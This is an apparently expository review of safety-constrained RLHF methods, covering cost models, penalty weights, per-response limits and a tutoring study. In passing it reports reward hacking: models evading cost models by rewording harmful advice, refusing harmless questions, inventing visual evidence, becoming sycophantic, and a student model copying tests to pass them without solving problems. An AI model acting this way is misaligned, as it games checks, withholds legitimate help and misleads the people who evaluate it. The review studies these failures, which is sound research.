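Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of responses. A reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model is then trained to score well on it. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers ranked each pair once for each quality, and they marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model was intended to give harmful responses a positive score and safe ones a negative score.

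Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to enforce and limited the average cost instead, using a Lagrangian method to adjust the penalty weight. Because safe responses have negative costs, they can offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses at −1 and one at +8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. The scores also have no natural unit, so the limit doesn't translate directly into a number of harmful responses per hundred.

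After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses from the language model Alpaca-7B fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found it more helpful. It's unclear how much of this improvement came from the constraint, because from the second round on, researchers also deliberately provoked harmful responses and added the successful prompts to the training data.

In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues compared the learned weight with seven fixed ones: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They reported that weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the goals better but improved the model less than the learned weight. GPT-4 judged the responses, and the win rates appear only in a graph. This search was finer than those in the 2017 and 2018 robot experiments, although a fixed weight of 1.5 or 3 might have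 come closer to matching the learned weight.

Separate judgements also made the crowdworkers more consistent. They agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. This modestly supports Ray and colleagues' conjecture that safety requirements are easier to learn separately. However, a developer can also combine separate scores using a fixed weight, so this result isn't an argument for a constraint.

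Later researchers have changed both the constraint and the training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which requires the constraint to hold with high confidence, and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original approach to models that also process images. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF as more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF, but notes that weighting conflicting rewards often also makes training less stable.

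### Cost models that misjudge responses

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) returned to a fixed penalty weight but applied it only to the part of the average cost above the limit. The paper proves that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if the weight is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute value a reward can have. If rewards can be negative, the weight actually has to be twice that, because two policies' average rewards can then differ by 2R_max.

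Human judges compared responses from the fixed-penalty model and Safe RLHF to 1,172 prompts. For harmlessness, they preferred the fixed-penalty model in 677 cases and Safe RLHF in 455. For helpfulness, they preferred the fixed-penalty model in 602 cases and Safe RLHF in 503. But Pandit and colleagues had also replaced the cost model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

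They had replaced the original cost model because it seemed to penalise words instead of meaning. For example, it classified "No—social engineering is dangerous and unethical; do not attempt it" as unsafe. In a test of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF model, the cost model marked only 94 as safe, while human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. Dai and colleagues had measured about 86% accuracy on their own data, so the cost model may have transferred poorly to the new prompts, many of which contained sensitive words or attempts to get around safety training.

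Pandit and colleagues attribute the keyword problem partly to the use of comparisons. When a cost model compares two safe responses, it has to score one as more harmful. They argue that with many responses per prompt, these comparisons outweigh the safety labels. However, in the loss function in Dai and colleagues' paper, every comparison also includes the labels of both responses, so five responses produce 10 comparison terms and 20 label terms. If the model could set each score freely, comparisons in which the responses were ranked correctly would never push a safe response's score above zero. The training data are a more likely cause.

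Such mistakes matter more during training than in ordinary use, because training favours responses that score well. If the cost model penalises certain words, the language model can reduce its measured cost by avoiding them while giving the same harmful advice. A Lagrangian weight does not protect against this or any other harm that the cost does not measure.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to find responses that earned undeserved rewards from a learned reward model, and another to detect those responses from the reward model's internal activity. A model trained to exploit rewards for code also became more sycophantic, without being rewarded for it. Cost models learn from human judgements in much the same way as reward models, so they probably have similar weaknesses.

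A language model can also satisfy a limit on harm by refusing to answer, much as a robot can avoid falling by standing still. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models that should answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Its main examples of reward hacking were refusing harmless questions, inventing visual evidence and repeating a template answer.

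### A fixed weight taken from a constrained run

In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) allowed Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that processes text and images, to help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. Unlike the average cost in Safe RLHF, these limits are rates that a developer can interpret, provided the scorer estimates them correctly.

Han used two scorers: Jev, a model built to estimate probabilities, and a general 4-billion-parameter language model with no extra training. The table shows the share of about 1,025 harmful test prompts on which the trained model gave harmful help. Each entry comes from one training run. The basic reward already favoured less harmful responses, so even the first row includes a fixed weight on harm.

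| Training method | Jev as scorer | General model as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reward only | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| Limits, with uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Extra fixed weight of 2 on harm | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Limits, with corrected scores | 5.7% | 7.1% |

The weight of 2 came from the constrained Jev run, where the learned weight peaked at about that value. A fixed weight of 2 worked about as well as the constraint with the same scorer. But the learned weight had settled at 1.42 by the end of training, and a fixed weight of 1.42 left harm at 12.0%, almost the same as with no extra penalty.

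With the general model as scorer, the fixed weight did better than the uncorrected limits. The scorer estimated the refusal rate at 18% when it was really 2%. The estimate couldn't fall to the 10% limit, because the true rate would have had to be about −6%. The weight on refusals therefore kept rising and pushed the model to answer more requests, including harmful ones. A fixed weight doesn't change in response to an error in the average score.

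Han corrected the scores by comparing them with another language model's labels for a few hundred training responses. Across three runs, the correction reduced harmful help from 11.9% to 6.1%. To confirm the cause, Han distorted Jev's scores without changing their order. When the scores overestimated harm, the penalty weight rose to its maximum of 10. When they underestimated it, the weight fell to zero and harm was as high as with no limit, so a scorer can make a constraint useless even if it ranks responses well.

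The training algorithm caused another problem. GRPO, a common method for language models, generates several responses to each prompt, subtracts the average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. For a harmful prompt with uncorrected scores, the reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the harm score and λ is the learned weight. The factor 1 + λ scales both the differences between rewards and their standard deviation, so it cancels out. A fixed weight would also cancel. Even with corrected scores, the learned weight rose above 3 without reducing harm.

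*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this by standardising the reward and each cost separately before weighting them. When Han combined this method with corrected scores, harmful help averaged 4.8% over three runs, compared with 8.9% for standard GRPO without limits. Refusals of 100 harmless test prompts rose from 1.3% to 4.0%. Instructing the original model to decline harmful requests reduced harmful help to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of the harmless prompts.

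### A limit on every response

All these methods limit averages. In *The Weakest Link*, Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026) instead enforced a limit on each response. Their experiments used distillation, which trains a small "student" model using a larger "teacher". They were concerned with faulty reasoning rather than harmful advice. Rewarding only correct final answers can teach a student to reach them by bad reasoning. One student had to work out the combined length of four fish as a percentage of a whale's length. It wrongly added the fish's combined length to the whale's before dividing, got 4.76%, and rounded to 5%, the correct answer.

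The cost of a token is −log of the probability that the teacher gives it, so less likely tokens have a higher cost. After every token, the average cost so far must be at most d. If it ever exceeds d, the reward becomes −20, whatever the student writes next. Otherwise, a correct answer gets a reward of 1. Unlike *Saute RL*, this method doesn't need the remaining budget as an extra input, because the student's input already includes all the text it has written. The student therefore doesn't need the teacher after training.

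They use a two-step example to show why no fixed weight on total cost is equivalent to a per-step limit. Suppose the limit d is 1, one response has costs of 1 and 1, and another has costs of 2 and 0. Both have a total cost of 2, but the second exceeds the limit on its first step. If the second response earns slightly more reward, an agent with any fixed weight on total cost prefers it.

The limit is much stricter early in a response than late in it. With d at 1.39, the value that worked best, the first token must have a probability of at least 25% under the teacher. But if the teacher gave each of the first 100 tokens a probability of 100%, the next token's negative log-probability can be as high as 140, and even a one-in-a-million token only reaches about 14. A serious mistake near the end of a long answer can therefore stay within the limit.

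The researchers compared this method with fixed weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on mathematics problems, and with a similar range on programming. The table shows the share of answers that were correct and had no reasoning errors according to another language model. For mathematics, the brackets show how many responses kept the average cost below 0.69 throughout, a stricter limit than the one used in training.

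| Task and student | No penalty | Best fixed weight | Limit on every response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Qwen | 27.5% (29%) | 29.5% (61%) | 30.0% (81%) |
| MATH, Llama | 12.9% (14%) | 12.5% (60%) | 14.1% (57%) |
| GSM-Symbolic, Qwen | 64.4% (1%) | 64.0% (0%) | 65.8% (84%) |
| Programming, Qwen | 1.8% | 34.0% | 34.2% |

The limit had the best result on every task, but its lead over the best fixed weight was at most 1.8 percentage points. On the 500 programming problems, the difference was one problem. Both methods did far better than no penalty on these problems, because the student trained without a penalty had learned to copy the tests from the prompt into its code. It passed the tests on 92% of the problems, almost always without solving them.

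The best fixed weight also varied between tasks, while the same limit worked best on all three mathematics tasks. Zimmer and colleagues add that a developer can use stored responses to test different limits, whereas each new weight requires another training run.

The guarantee did not carry over fully to new problems. Students met the limit in nearly 100% of responses during training, but those trained with the stricter limit of 0.69 met it in only 87%, 63% and 60% of test responses on the three mathematics tasks. The teacher's probabilities are also a weak measure of sound reasoning. On GSM-Symbolic, the unpenalised student broke the limit in 99% of its responses, yet 64% of its answers were correct and had no detected errors.

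### A tutor rewarded for engagement

A tutoring program can keep students busy without teaching them much. In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) trained tutors to choose the next concept for a simulated student. The reward measured engagement, and three costs covered slow progress, undemanding activities and engagement without learning. The method limits these costs with Lagrangian weights. It also blocks any concept whose prerequisites the student hasn't mastered, as a shield would.

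In a simulation with 15 concepts, MC-CPO reduced engagement from 34.64 to 32.73. An index combining engagement with the three costs (lower is better) fell from 69.9 to 44.5. With 25 concepts, the index fell from 70.5 to 39.2, and 8 of 10 runs met all three limits. Tutors trained with a fixed adjustment to the reward did no better than tutors without one. In the 25-concept simulation, the researchers tried five adjustment sizes from 0.05 to 5, and all gave identical results.

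Olukola and Rahimi conclude that fixed penalties may be ineffective in realistic tutoring systems, but their explanation supports a narrower conclusion. The adjustment at this scale was a weight multiplied by the student's progress on each step. That progress was close to zero, so raising the weight from 0.05 to 5 made little difference. MC-CPO learned from the three costs, which were much larger, so the two methods didn't receive the same information about safety.

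The 15-concept result is harder to explain. The fixed penalties did use two of the costs in that case, with weights of 0.5 and 1. At the reported cost levels, these penalties would have removed about 80% of the tutor's reward, yet its results matched those of the unpenalised tutor to the last digit. The penalty may never have affected training, perhaps because of a programming error.

In the study's simplest task, the tutor can choose an engaging but useless activity worth 1 point or a useful one worth 0.6. MC-CPO learned to choose the useful activity, but any fixed penalty above 0.4 on the useless activity would also make the useful one the best choice. The results tables for this task omit the fixed-penalty tutor.

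The researchers also built simulations from the records of two real tutoring platforms. On data from Junyi Academy in Taiwan, MC-CPO increased the average learning gain per episode by 18%, though none of its ten runs met all three limits. On XES3G5M, a Chinese mathematics dataset, they report a 54% increase. But the unpenalised tutor's engagement, index and three costs on XES3G5M match those in the 15-concept simulation, apart from rounding. Such a match is very unlikely between two different environments, so the XES3G5M results may not come from the real data.
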